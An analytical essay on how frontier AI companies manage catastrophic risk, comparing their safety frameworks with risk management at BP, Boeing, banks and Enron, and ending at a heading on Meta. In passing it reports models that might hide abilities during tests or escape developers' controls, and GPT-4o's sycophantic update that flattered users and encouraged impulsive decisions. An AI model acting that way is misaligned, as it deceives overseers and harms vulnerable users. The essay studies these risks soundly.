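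The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains newer grades. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the index in July and included version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy. The index used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but a panel of independent experts set the grades. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies had published no framework, and each received a D− or an F.

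Letter grades can't be converted into SaferAI's percentages, so they don't show whether the frameworks have improved. The panel made similar complaints, though. It found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Some gaps had narrowed. In April 2026, for example, Meta published a new framework that covers loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. SaferAI had criticised the earlier version for leaving this out.

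### The case for more risk management

Siméon Campos and Malcolm Murray, who worked on both SaferAI papers, think AI companies should adopt much more of established risk management. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett made a related case in their review of which risk assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries would suit AI companies. A survey led by Schuett found that experts broadly supported many of the practices in SaferAI's criteria.

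Campos and colleagues propose that companies first set a risk tolerance, then use it to choose both capability thresholds and safeguards. In their invented example, the tolerance is a 1% yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage. Experts in the example estimate that a model scoring 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, would push the risk above this limit unless the company protected it to a certain security standard. A company with such a model must meet the standard or stop development. This method ties capability thresholds to a probability of harm, which the companies' own thresholds lack, although Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are still difficult to make.

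A company that knows any two of its risk tolerance, its model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards can work out the third. Few safeguards exist against the most serious dangers, so a company would often have to limit its model's capabilities. This could make the method very expensive to follow, so it is hard to dismiss as paperwork.

For governance, their proposal separates the people who take risks from those who check them. Many companies call this arrangement the three lines of defence:

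- The first line consists of the managers who make decisions and own the resulting risks.
- The second is a risk officer and a central team, who advise the managers and challenge their decisions.
- The third is internal audit, which checks whether the process works and reports to the board instead of to management.

In an AI company, the head of a product might be responsible for managing the risk that criminals misuse it. The risk officer could dispute the product head's estimate of that risk, and an auditor could check whether staff had run the tests they reported. This separation is meant to keep the company from basing its safety judgments on deadlines and sales targets.

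The companies' frameworks often don't separate these lines clearly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves some decisions about training and releasing models, and also oversees the policy that governs those decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belonged to the first line or the second. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group but only 50% for the group's ability to challenge management, because leadership can make decisions without it. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the group.

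Other reviews partly support the case for more risk management. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that emerging safety practices are often misaligned with established risk management and may even undermine it. They identify three kinds of problem: experts don't yet agree on the science, AI practice conflicts with established methods, or companies have failed to apply methods that everyone accepts. More risk management in its existing form would help most with the third kind and less with the others, partly because most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems with a few known uses.

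Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. SaferAI similarly found that only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios. For example, xAI broke the development of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. But Ziosi, Gealy and others found that companies often don't state how they define risk. Without a stated definition, even a complete list of scenarios wouldn't show how a company decides which of them matter most.

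The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more descriptive. It finds that many frameworks use similar methods but differ in their thresholds, testing frequency and safety margins. Some commit the company to deleting a dangerous model's weights if necessary, while others only commit it to pausing development. A minority of frameworks also cover harms such as large-scale unlawful discrimination and child sexual exploitation. These harms hurt the public but could also expose a company to lawsuits and prosecution, so we can't infer a company's motive from its decision to cover them.

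### Critics who doubt that this is enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues that the frameworks imply unwarranted confidence. A promise to apply safeguards when a model reaches a certain ability is reassuring only if the company can detect that ability in time and has safeguards that work. Companies may meet neither condition for loss of control. A model might hide its abilities during tests, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Anthropic, for example, intended to develop an argument that its models were safe, but its framework didn't explain how.

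A risk officer can't supply a safeguard that nobody has invented. More governance could even make the problem worse if it led the public to trust a framework with no answer to the main danger. Campos and colleagues agree that the safeguards are missing, writing that as of early 2025 nobody had demonstrated a method that could give strong assurance that a large language model was safe. They argue that a company that can't meet the required standard must stop. This would address MIRI's objection if companies kept to it and could measure the risk, but the four best scores for a commitment to stop were only 50%.

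The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that AI companies borrow the language of safety engineering while lowering its standards. A good test of this claim is the "safety case", which in engineering is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Several frameworks use the term or the idea, but SaferAI found that none showed in advance that its safeguards would keep risk below a stated limit. In the second version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would update its safety cases through further testing and revised threat models. In the third, it said it "may" update them if monitoring after release makes this necessary.

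Aviation is very different. Campos and colleagues cite as a model the US limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. The aviation authority sets this limit, and a manufacturer can't relax it even if a competitor's aircraft is less safe.

Several AI frameworks make comparisons with competitors. Google DeepMind added a clause to the third version of its framework that lets it consider how much risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that inconsistent thresholds could lead to a race to the bottom. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made the opposing argument that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards.

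Safety engineering may still have something to offer AI companies, despite Khlaaf's criticism. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes rebuilding safety cases for frontier AI on the best practice of safety assurance. It credits existing work on AI safety cases with clarifying the risks of deployment, but argues that companies need to consider a system's abilities throughout its life. This would be harder than in aviation, which improved its safety over decades by learning from accidents. An AI company may not get the chance to learn from the worst accidents, and its next model may have abilities that no earlier one had.

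Khlaaf and the SaferAI researchers both look to older industries, which have more than one tradition of managing risk. Campos and colleagues take their methods for modelling accidents from nuclear power and aviation, where the aim is to prevent harm to people. They take much of their governance advice from COSO, banking and the rules for listed companies. They note that most industries call the central risk team they recommend "Enterprise Risk Management" (ERM). If critics are right that ERM directs attention to the company's own losses, AI companies that follow this advice could develop the same fault.

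### Whether a high score would put the public first

Campos and colleagues try to avoid this problem by defining risk tolerance as the risk that society is willing to accept. They say that regulators should in principle set it through a democratic process, and that companies should consult the public until regulators do. But the later SaferAI study defines tolerance as the most risk that the company or organisation is willing to accept. Its examples include deaths and economic damage, so the definition is plainly meant to cover harm to the public, but a company could meet it with a limit that suited its shareholders.

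Consulting the public or regulators about risk tolerance makes almost no difference to a company's score, because the criterion carries only about 0.9% of the total weight. Google DeepMind scored 10% on it, and every other company scored 0%.

By contrast, governance carries 25% of the weight. A company with perfect governance and a zero on every other criterion would score 25% overall and rank third, just ahead of G42. It could have a risk officer, an internal audit team and a board committee, and still use its three lines of defence to enforce a risk register that ranked the $10 billion copyright suit above the $10 trillion catastrophe.

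If another company's framework contained only a numerical limit on expected deaths and a ranking of risks by how many people they might kill, it could get full marks for defining its risk tolerance (7% of the weight) and for prioritising severe and probable risks (0.6%). Its overall score would be 7.6%, about the same as Cohere's, even though, unlike Cohere's, it put the public first.

SaferAI gave Cohere 75% for prioritising risks, the highest score of the twelve companies. Cohere assesses the likelihood and severity of harms and grades them from low to very high, much as a company does with a risk matrix. NVIDIA, which scored 50%, multiplies likelihood, severity and observability. SaferAI rewarded both for having a clear process. But categories and multiplied scores can put risks in the wrong order, as Cox showed, and a clear process can also omit risks. Cohere's framework sets aside nuclear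 and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because the company considers studies of their likelihood too immature.

Good governance can still benefit the public. If a framework counts everyone's losses, an independent auditor can stop a manager from quietly ignoring them. The Future of Life Institute also assesses whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit, which is closer to the critics' concern. This is one of four indicators in its governance section, where Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The other three concern whistleblowing, and the reviewers chose their own weights, so the grades don't show how each company did on this question alone.

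The scores can't show whether companies rank risks by their own losses, because none of the twelve published the probabilities and severities that would reveal its ranking. Listed companies in the United States must already describe the risks they face in their annual reports, and Campos and colleagues at SaferAI suggest extending this requirement to the risks that AI companies' products pose to society. If companies included an estimate for each risk, readers could compare the risks a company faces with those it thinks it poses to society.

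## What large corporate failures show about risk management

AI companies haven't published their internal risk registers, emails and staff evaluations, but investigators obtained such records after some disasters in other industries. Those records, written before anything went wrong, help distinguish four faults: counting the wrong losses, scoring them badly, missing a risk altogether, and giving no authority to the people who noticed a risk.

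### BP's Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from the drilling company Transocean. Eleven people died, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days. The US offshore drilling regulator's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (BOEMRE, 2011) traces the blowout mainly to cement in the well that failed to hold back the oil and gas. The crew had also misread a pressure test that should have revealed the problem.

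A BP standard issued in January 2009 required each facility to keep a risk register and a plan for managing the risks in it. The Macondo team kept its register in a spreadsheet, where staff could file a risk under health and safety, environment, reputation, cost, schedule, production, reserves or net present value. They identified 23 risks and filed all of them under cost, production or schedule. They even filed a well-control problem, which can become a blowout, under cost.

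The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that BP's Macondo team considered only cost when it rated an uncontrolled well-control event as a "medium" risk that would cost $1 million to $3 million. The team was apparently thinking of losing the hole, perhaps because of a stuck pipe, rather than of a blowout. For a risk of this size, BP's method required further safeguards only "where cost beneficial", and the team proposed none.

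BP appears to have counted the wrong losses, since the team recorded a danger to people's lives as an expense. The team also underestimated that expense. The blowout cost BP about $50 billion, more than 16,000 times the top of the team's range. Even a register that counted only BP's losses would have ranked a blowout near the top if the team had scored the right event. The two mistakes may be connected, because a team has to imagine an explosion to estimate how many workers an event could kill, but can stop at a stuck pipe if it considers only cost and delay.

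The team's planning process, "Beyond the Best", encouraged the narrower question. It defined risks as uncertain future events that could have "an impact on the delivery of well objectives", which is close to ISO's definition.

Investigators disagree about whether the team could have recorded a safety risk in its register. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), the register did not include safety as an element. But BOEMRE lists health and safety among the available categories, and the Chemical Safety Board also describes a safety option. If the category existed and nobody used it, adding a column for public harm to an AI company's register might not change much.

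The team also stopped using the register. BOEMRE found no risk analysis with it after 20 June 2009, ten months before the blowout, and criticised the team for using it instead of the risk assessment tool that BP recommended. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board partly excuses the team's choice of tool, because BP moved its Gulf drilling teams to the new one only after the Macondo team had developed its register. However, the Board's dates differ from BOEMRE's, as it describes a register that the team completed in January 2010.

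In the weeks before the blowout, the team made a series of decisions without putting them through BP's formal risk assessments. BOEMRE lists seven that saved both money and rig time, and judges that at least five of them increased the risk. One was to use six centralizers instead of 21. These devices hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. In an email about the decision, an engineer wrote that a colleague was "right on the risk/reward equation", but the investigators found no calculation of the risks and rewards.

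BP's team does not seem to have compared the delay from installing the extra centralizers with the cost of a blowout, though a rough calculation would have been easy. BP paid about $533,000 a day for the rig, and the manager who opposed the centralizers wrote that installing them would take ten hours, which comes to about $222,000 of rig time. Given a possible loss of $50 billion, paying this would have been in BP's own interest if it reduced the chance of a blowout by even one in 225,000. The manager also worried that the centralizers might get stuck, and nobody knows whether they would have prevented the blowout.

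BP also rewarded its staff for saving money. BOEMRE reviewed the performance evaluations of 13 people who worked on Macondo and found that 12 of the evaluations measured cost savings, but it found no comparable measure for safety. The National Commission found that BP's forms did put safety first, but measured it by factors such as recordable injuries and safety meetings. A team could do well on these measures while making a blowout more likely.

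By the time of the blowout, BP had spent more than $142 million on a well it had expected to cost $96 million, and the work was at least 38 days late. Almost all staff denied that this had made them hurry, but the commission's lawyers thought it reasonable to infer that the overruns had affected decisions, consciously or not. BOEMRE found no explicit statement that anyone had knowingly accepted more danger to save money.

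### Did the process fail, or did BP ignore it?

A defender of enterprise risk management (ERM) could argue that the Macondo blowout shows what happens when a company ignores it. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had developed a better risk management process for rare, severe accidents, which measured severity by harm to health, safety and the environment. For major drilling risks, the lowest severity level BP used began at three deaths, and the highest began at 100.

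In January 2010, BP identified blowouts as one of the two highest major-accident risks in its Gulf drilling. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had carried out its full process for managing such risks only for rigs it owned. It owned just one drilling rig in the Gulf and hired the rest. Transocean had assessed the Deepwater Horizon separately, and in all there were three assessments of much the same danger.

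| Assessment | Event considered | Measure of severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP's Macondo register | Loss of the hole | $1m–$3m in costs | Medium risk; no further action |
| Transocean's assessment of the rig (2004) | Blowout | "Extremely severe" | Medium risk; no recommendations |
| BP's major-accident process (2010) | Blowouts across its Gulf drilling | Deaths, injuries and environmental damage | One of the two highest risks; no full study of the Deepwater Horizon |

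Transocean's staff scored the risk badly but avoided the other mistakes. They considered a blowout and recognised that it would be terrible. But under their rules, they could rate its likelihood "medium" only if a blowout had already happened on that rig. If they knew only of blowouts elsewhere in the industry, they had to rate it "low". A rig still in operation has never had a blowout that sank it, so the worst kind of blowout could never score above "low".

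BP's better process and the timing of its rollout are both good evidence that enterprise risk management (ERM) was ignored. The Gulf drilling teams did not have to align their risk management with BP's newer safety standard until June 2010, two months after the blowout. BP and Transocean had also agreed on a document to reconcile their safety systems, but it dealt mostly with matters such as falls, protective equipment and travel. Both companies could have done better without a new theory of risk.

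However, BP's written rules were also at fault. The National Commission found that the rules required outside experts to review a well before drilling, but largely let the team decide whether to analyse risks formally once drilling began. Almost all the decisions that may have contributed to the blowout came after that point. The team did use the risk process when they scored the well-control problem, but under that process a medium risk needed no further safeguards unless these saved money.

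The rival view is also hard to disprove if its supporters treat every disaster as a failure to apply ERM. A process that works well only when people have plenty of time is poorly suited to a drilling rig, or to an AI company rushing to release a model. But BP's major-accident process weakens the argument that corporate risk management must overlook deaths that don't appear in a company's accounts. That process counted them, although another BP method, at least as its staff used it, did not.

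The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) recommends that companies appoint a senior safety official who reports to the head of the company and can stop work. The authority to stop work would not have been enough by itself. Transocean, which owned the rig, already required every employee to stop an unsafe operation, but the federal offshore regulator, BOEMRE, found no evidence that anyone aboard on the day of the blowout identified a risk that would justify doing so.

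### Boeing's hazard class

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later required the software to use data from two sensors.

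Boeing had relied on a single sensor partly because its engineers classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard. Aviation engineers class a possible failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. A "major" failure must happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one no more than about once in a billion. Boeing chose "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

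*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, identifies faulty assumptions about pilots' response times as one of the causes of the disaster. It also describes a test in which a Boeing pilot took about ten seconds to respond, with a "catastrophic" result.

Unlike BP's register, this scale measured harm to people, but Boeing scored the hazard wrongly by putting it in too low a class. The case is awkward for people who cite aviation as a model for AI, because the strict limit on catastrophic failures was already in force. By calling the failure major, Boeing could meet a limit 10,000 times looser. A capability threshold can go wrong in the same way if the company misjudges what its model can do.

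Boeing also had commercial reasons to treat MCAS as a minor change. It was competing with Airbus' new A320neo, and JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that this pressure led it to cut costs and keep to its production schedule. Airlines wanted to avoid the expense of retraining pilots in simulators, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if regulators required such training. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* notes that Boeing tried to persuade regulators not to require the training, and left MCAS out of the crew manuals.

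The belief that pilots would cope without special training supported the lower hazard class and helped Boeing sell an aircraft that pilots could fly without going back to the simulator. This doesn't prove that Boeing chose the hazard class to save money. People can sincerely hold a profitable belief, but they have less reason to test it.

The regulator, the FAA, did not correct the mistake. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", so the experts lacked authority within the regulator. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash killed 157 people. Even with a correct estimate,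 the FAA still had to decide how many deaths were acceptable and how quickly to act.

### Risk officers whom managers could overrule

Before the 2008 financial crisis, large banks had far more sophisticated risk models than BP's spreadsheet and employed many people to run them. Yet in 2011 the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that failures of governance and risk management at many large financial institutions were a key cause of the crisis.

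Citigroup, for example, held about $40 billion of mortgage-backed securities that were supposed to be very safe. Charles Prince, its former chief executive, told the commission that a warning of a one-in-a-billion chance that they would go bad would not have been useful to him. If the chance really had been that small, he would have been right, because the expected loss would have been only $40. But the securities lost a large part of their value within a couple of years, and the government had to rescue the bank.

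Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks' models scored risk badly even though they used numbers rather than the coloured cells of a risk matrix. They often relied on recent data from a period of rising house prices, and on credit ratings that proved far too generous. Replacing a risk matrix with probabilities can fix the arithmetic, but it doesn't help if the probability of the worst event is wrong by a factor of millions. Estimates of an AI catastrophe rest on even less data.

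At Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, the risk staff also lacked power. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, found that managers had repeatedly exceeded or raised the bank's risk limits as they bought more property and made more risky loans. In 2007 the bank moved its chief risk officer to a job dealing with government regulators. It also left some of its riskiest investments out of its stress tests, which estimate losses in a bad market, so it failed to measure some of its risks. Valukas concluded that the business decisions were bad in hindsight but mostly within managers' legal discretion.

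Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had a large and well-regarded department for assessing the risks of its deals. In 1999 its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, set up a partnership, which he would run, to trade with Enron. One of the partnership's first deals was supposed to protect Enron against a fall in the value of an investment. Vince Kaminski, who led Enron's research group, later told a board committee investigating under the law school dean William Powers that he had advised against the deal because Fastow had a conflict of interest, the terms favoured the partnership, and the protection depended largely on Enron's own shares.

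Enron went ahead despite its own specialists' objections. One especially important objection was that Enron's own shares backed the protection, so it would shrink as the company got into trouble. The specialists had found the risk and understood it, but they lacked the authority to stop the deal.

Enron's board did not provide that authority either. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2002 that the directors had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting and conflicts of interest. In *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron*, Winecoff (2024) adds that leaders ignored or punished employees who raised concerns about the accounts, and that Enron paid its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million in 2000. Winecoff argues that AI companies' risk teams often can't force changes either, so they end up working with the product teams that welcome them instead of those that most need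 their help.

The view that ERM was ignored fits Enron and Lehman better than BP, because managers at Enron and Lehman overruled people who were doing their jobs. But ERM leaves the final decision to management and the board. If both want to take the risk, they can hear the objection, accept the risk and still claim to have followed the process. OpenAI's leadership can likewise overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, though a board committee can reverse the leadership's decisions.

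The financial cases are also weak evidence that companies protect themselves at the public's expense. Enron and Lehman failed to protect even themselves, and their shareholders lost almost everything. Others suffered too, including employees and taxpayers, but a risk department concerned only with the company's survival would have had ample reason to object.

### What a larger sample adds

Cass Business School's *Roads to Ruin* (2011) looked for patterns across corporate crises. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, commissioned the study, and Crawford and Lockton, two companies in the insurance business, sponsored it. Its 18 case studies cover 23 companies, including BP, AIG and Northern Rock, and the 23 had more than $6 trillion in assets before their crises (FM magazine, *Understanding the causes of corporate failure*). Companies faced bankruptcy in seven cases, and the chair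 or chief executive lost their job in eleven, according to the blog post *The Roads To Ruin* (amarbheenick, 2011).

The researchers found seven types of underlying risk that boards had missed or ignored. Insurance Post's *Airmic 2011* (2011) describes one as "risk blindness", a tendency to overlook danger in the pursuit of reward. Finyear's *Information glass ceiling keeps non-execs in the dark* describes another, a "glass ceiling" that kept vital facts about risk from reaching outside directors. Ordinary risk registers are poorly suited to finding such problems, because the people who would have to list an overconfident chief executive as a risk usually work for that executive.

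The study recommends that boards and risk specialists work more closely together. The risk managers' association that paid for the research had an obvious interest in this advice, though it may still be good. The sample also contains only companies that had a crisis. Suppose 15 of 18 failed companies had boards that got poor information about risk. That share would be striking if only half of all large companies had such boards, but if five in six did, the failed companies would be no different from the rest in this respect.

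The researchers also chose events that badly hurt the companies involved, which matters more for the critics' charge. Their sample would leave out a company that cost the public billions without facing a crisis of its own, as with the AI-written scams in the earlier example. Even a perfect study of corporate crises would therefore miss the harms that a company-centred register is most likely to miss. The official inquiries into Macondo and the 737 MAX have a similar bias, since sudden disasters attract investigators more than diffuse losses do.

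Statistical studies can deal with the first problem by comparing companies that failed with others that did not. In a 2013 study, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli did this for more than 70 large American bank holding companies. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive paid well relative to the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often.

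Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had less tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks did better in the crisis if their chief risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive.

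These results fit the lesson of Lehman and Enron, that risk officers need power as well as information. They are better evidence than those cases because they include banks that came through the crisis well, but they don't prove that the risk officers made the difference. Cautious directors may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. If so, giving a reckless bank a powerful risk officer might achieve little.

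The evidence for ERM as a whole is more mixed. In 2011, Robert Hoyt and Andre Liebenberg compared 117 publicly traded American insurers and found that those using ERM were worth about 20% more, relative to their assets, than similar insurers without it. They identified ERM users by searching public documents for terms such as "chief risk officer", so they may have measured how insurers described themselves more than how those insurers managed risk. A 20% gain also seems large for a change in management process, and well-run insurers may simply have been more likely to adopt ERM.

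In the same year, Michael McShane, Anil Nair and Elzotbek Rustambekov used a better measure, Standard & Poor's ratings of risk management at 82 insurers. Insurers with good traditional risk management were worth more than those with poor risk management, but insurers that had gone further and achieved full ERM were not worth any more than that. Donald Pagach and Richard Warr studied companies that had appointed chief risk officers and found little effect on a wide range of financial measures.

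Most of this research covers banks and insurers, which have large amounts of data on past losses and regulators who examine their accounts. An AI company has no such data or regulators for the risk of mass casualties. So even if a strong risk function reduces loan losses, it might do less to reduce dangers that nobody has experienced.

These studies also measure success by what happens to the company. To see why that matters, suppose the $500 billion AI company in the earlier example has two risk departments. One prevents the copyright suit, and the other halves both the chance of the catastrophe and the losses from scams.

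| Risk department | Gain to the company | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents the copyright suit | $2bn | At most $2bn |
| Halves the catastrophe risk and the scams | $0.275bn | $7.5bn |

The first department would score about seven times higher than the second in a study of company value, although the second does at least 3.75 times as much good. Share prices and profits can show whether risk management protects shareholders. To test whether it protects everyone else, researchers would have to compare companies' risk departments with the deaths, injuries, pollution and customer losses the companies caused.

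## How AI companies have weighed risks in practice

Investigators could read BP's risk register and its engineers' emails, but AI companies rarely publish such records. Outsiders rely on what the companies tell investors, what they publish about their own models, a few leaked documents, and decisions that became public because something went wrong.

### Risks to investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. US securities law requires companies going public to describe whatever could make their shares a risky investment, so the risk factors in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) are meant to cover risks to the company. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that these risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

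Many of the harms listed in Anthropic's S-1 also appear in the Risk Reports it publishes under its safety framework. The table compares the risk factors quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* with Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*.

| Harm | What Anthropic told investors | What Anthropic wrote in its Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Models acting against people's intentions | They could undermine its research, weaken its systems or escape its controls | They could make a later global catastrophe more likely; risk "very low but not negligible" |
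| Biological and chemical weapons | Misuse in biology could do even more harm than recent AI-assisted cyberattacks | Two separate threats: known weapons ("very low but not negligible") and new ones (low, with substantial uncertainty) |
| Concentration of power | AI could concentrate power and wealth and destabilise the geopolitical order | Automated research could upset the balance of power within and between nations; risk "very low" |
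| Cyberattacks | Criminals could use its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure | Outside the four priority threats; other teams study it |
| Dispute with the Pentagon | It could damage the company's reputation and drive away customers | Outside the four priority threats |

The S-1 mostly covers the damage rogue models could do to Anthropic's own code and research, while the Risk Report covers what that damage could lead to for everyone else. But Anthropic also warns in the S-1 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For investors, this is a warning about uninsured losses, but it also implies that victims might go unpaid.

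Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. This is a reasonable complaint about what the law requires, but weak evidence about how Anthropic ranks risks, because even a company that cared only about the public would have had to disclose the risks to investors. The length of a warning doesn't show how much priority the company gives the risk either. Investors can sue over an important omission, so lawyers have reason to include remote dangers, and some risks take longer to explain.

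Companies may also want to reassure investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He thinks it understated both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, anyone who infers Anthropic's priorities from its S-1 will think the company more selfish than it is.

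The filing shows a clear conflict between Anthropic's commercial success and safety. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose.

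Ordinary companies' annual reports have the same bias towards exposure. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues analysed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies listed in the United States. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, but they increasingly mentioned dangers such as fraud and cyberattacks too. Many disclosures were generic or gave few details about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

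The Conference Board, a business research group, found in 2025 that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. The most common was damage to reputation, which 38% mentioned. Harm to other people can hurt a company by damaging its reputation. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects thousands of applicants, the applicants bear most of the harm, but investors read about it as a threat to the employer's reputation.

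### How Anthropic chooses its priorities

The February Risk Report comes closer to showing how a developer ranks dangers. Anthropic prioritizes threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging. Sometimes it roughly estimates expected harm, which it defines without reference to its own losses. At other times it reasons informally about which threats would have the highest expected harm.

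Other criteria could still distort the result. Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. This is a sensible check on far-fetched scenarios, but it relies on past events, as did Transocean's rule that a blowout could be rated a "medium" likelihood only if one had already happened on the same rig. Anthropic's exception for AI makes its rule much safer, provided that staff use the exception.

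In the report, Anthropic also made early use of the policy's test of benefits against risks. It concluded that its work so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test", because the risks were low and continuing kept the company in a position to do good. Its examples included safety research, advice to policymakers and discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, but it didn't estimate the total value of these benefits. It wrote that it shouldn't preserve its position at the frontier "at all costs", but also that these benefits might matter more to the argument if the risks rose.

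The four ratings left out one large possible harm. By showing that AI is profitable, Anthropic may attract investment to the whole industry and help less careful developers catch up. It called this a meaningful caveat to its conclusions about low risk, and said it was unclear whether faster progress would be good or bad overall. Anthropic thus considered an effect beyond its own finances but couldn't rate it.

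### The chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to the account OpenAI published on 2 May, its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. One cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another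 signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times in November 2025 that users in the trial had also been more likely to return to the chatbot each day. This makes the decision look more commercial than it does in OpenAI's own account. But neither account suggests that OpenAI estimated the harm to users and then accepted it. The company had measured what users liked but had only a feeling about what might hurt them. The Macondo team similarly compared a known cost in rig time with a danger it hadn't calculated.

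The harm became more visible that August, when the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, but denied in court that it had caused the death. In October it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Out of 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures don't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped.

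OpenAI said that it had improved its latest model with the help of more than 170 clinicians, reducing responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted by 65–80%. It also added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release tests. That same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT warned staff of severe competitive pressure and said that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

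OpenAI made its chatbot safer while worrying about the effect on its popularity. The lawsuit and the publicity gave it a financial reason to act, so its response is consistent with both concern for users and concern for itself. The episode does show a gap in coverage, because harm spread over many distressed users didn't belong to any tracked category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the company's ordinary release tests had missed it too. Anthropic's Risk Report likewise leaves self-harm and user delusions to other research.

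### Fines and scam advertisements at Meta

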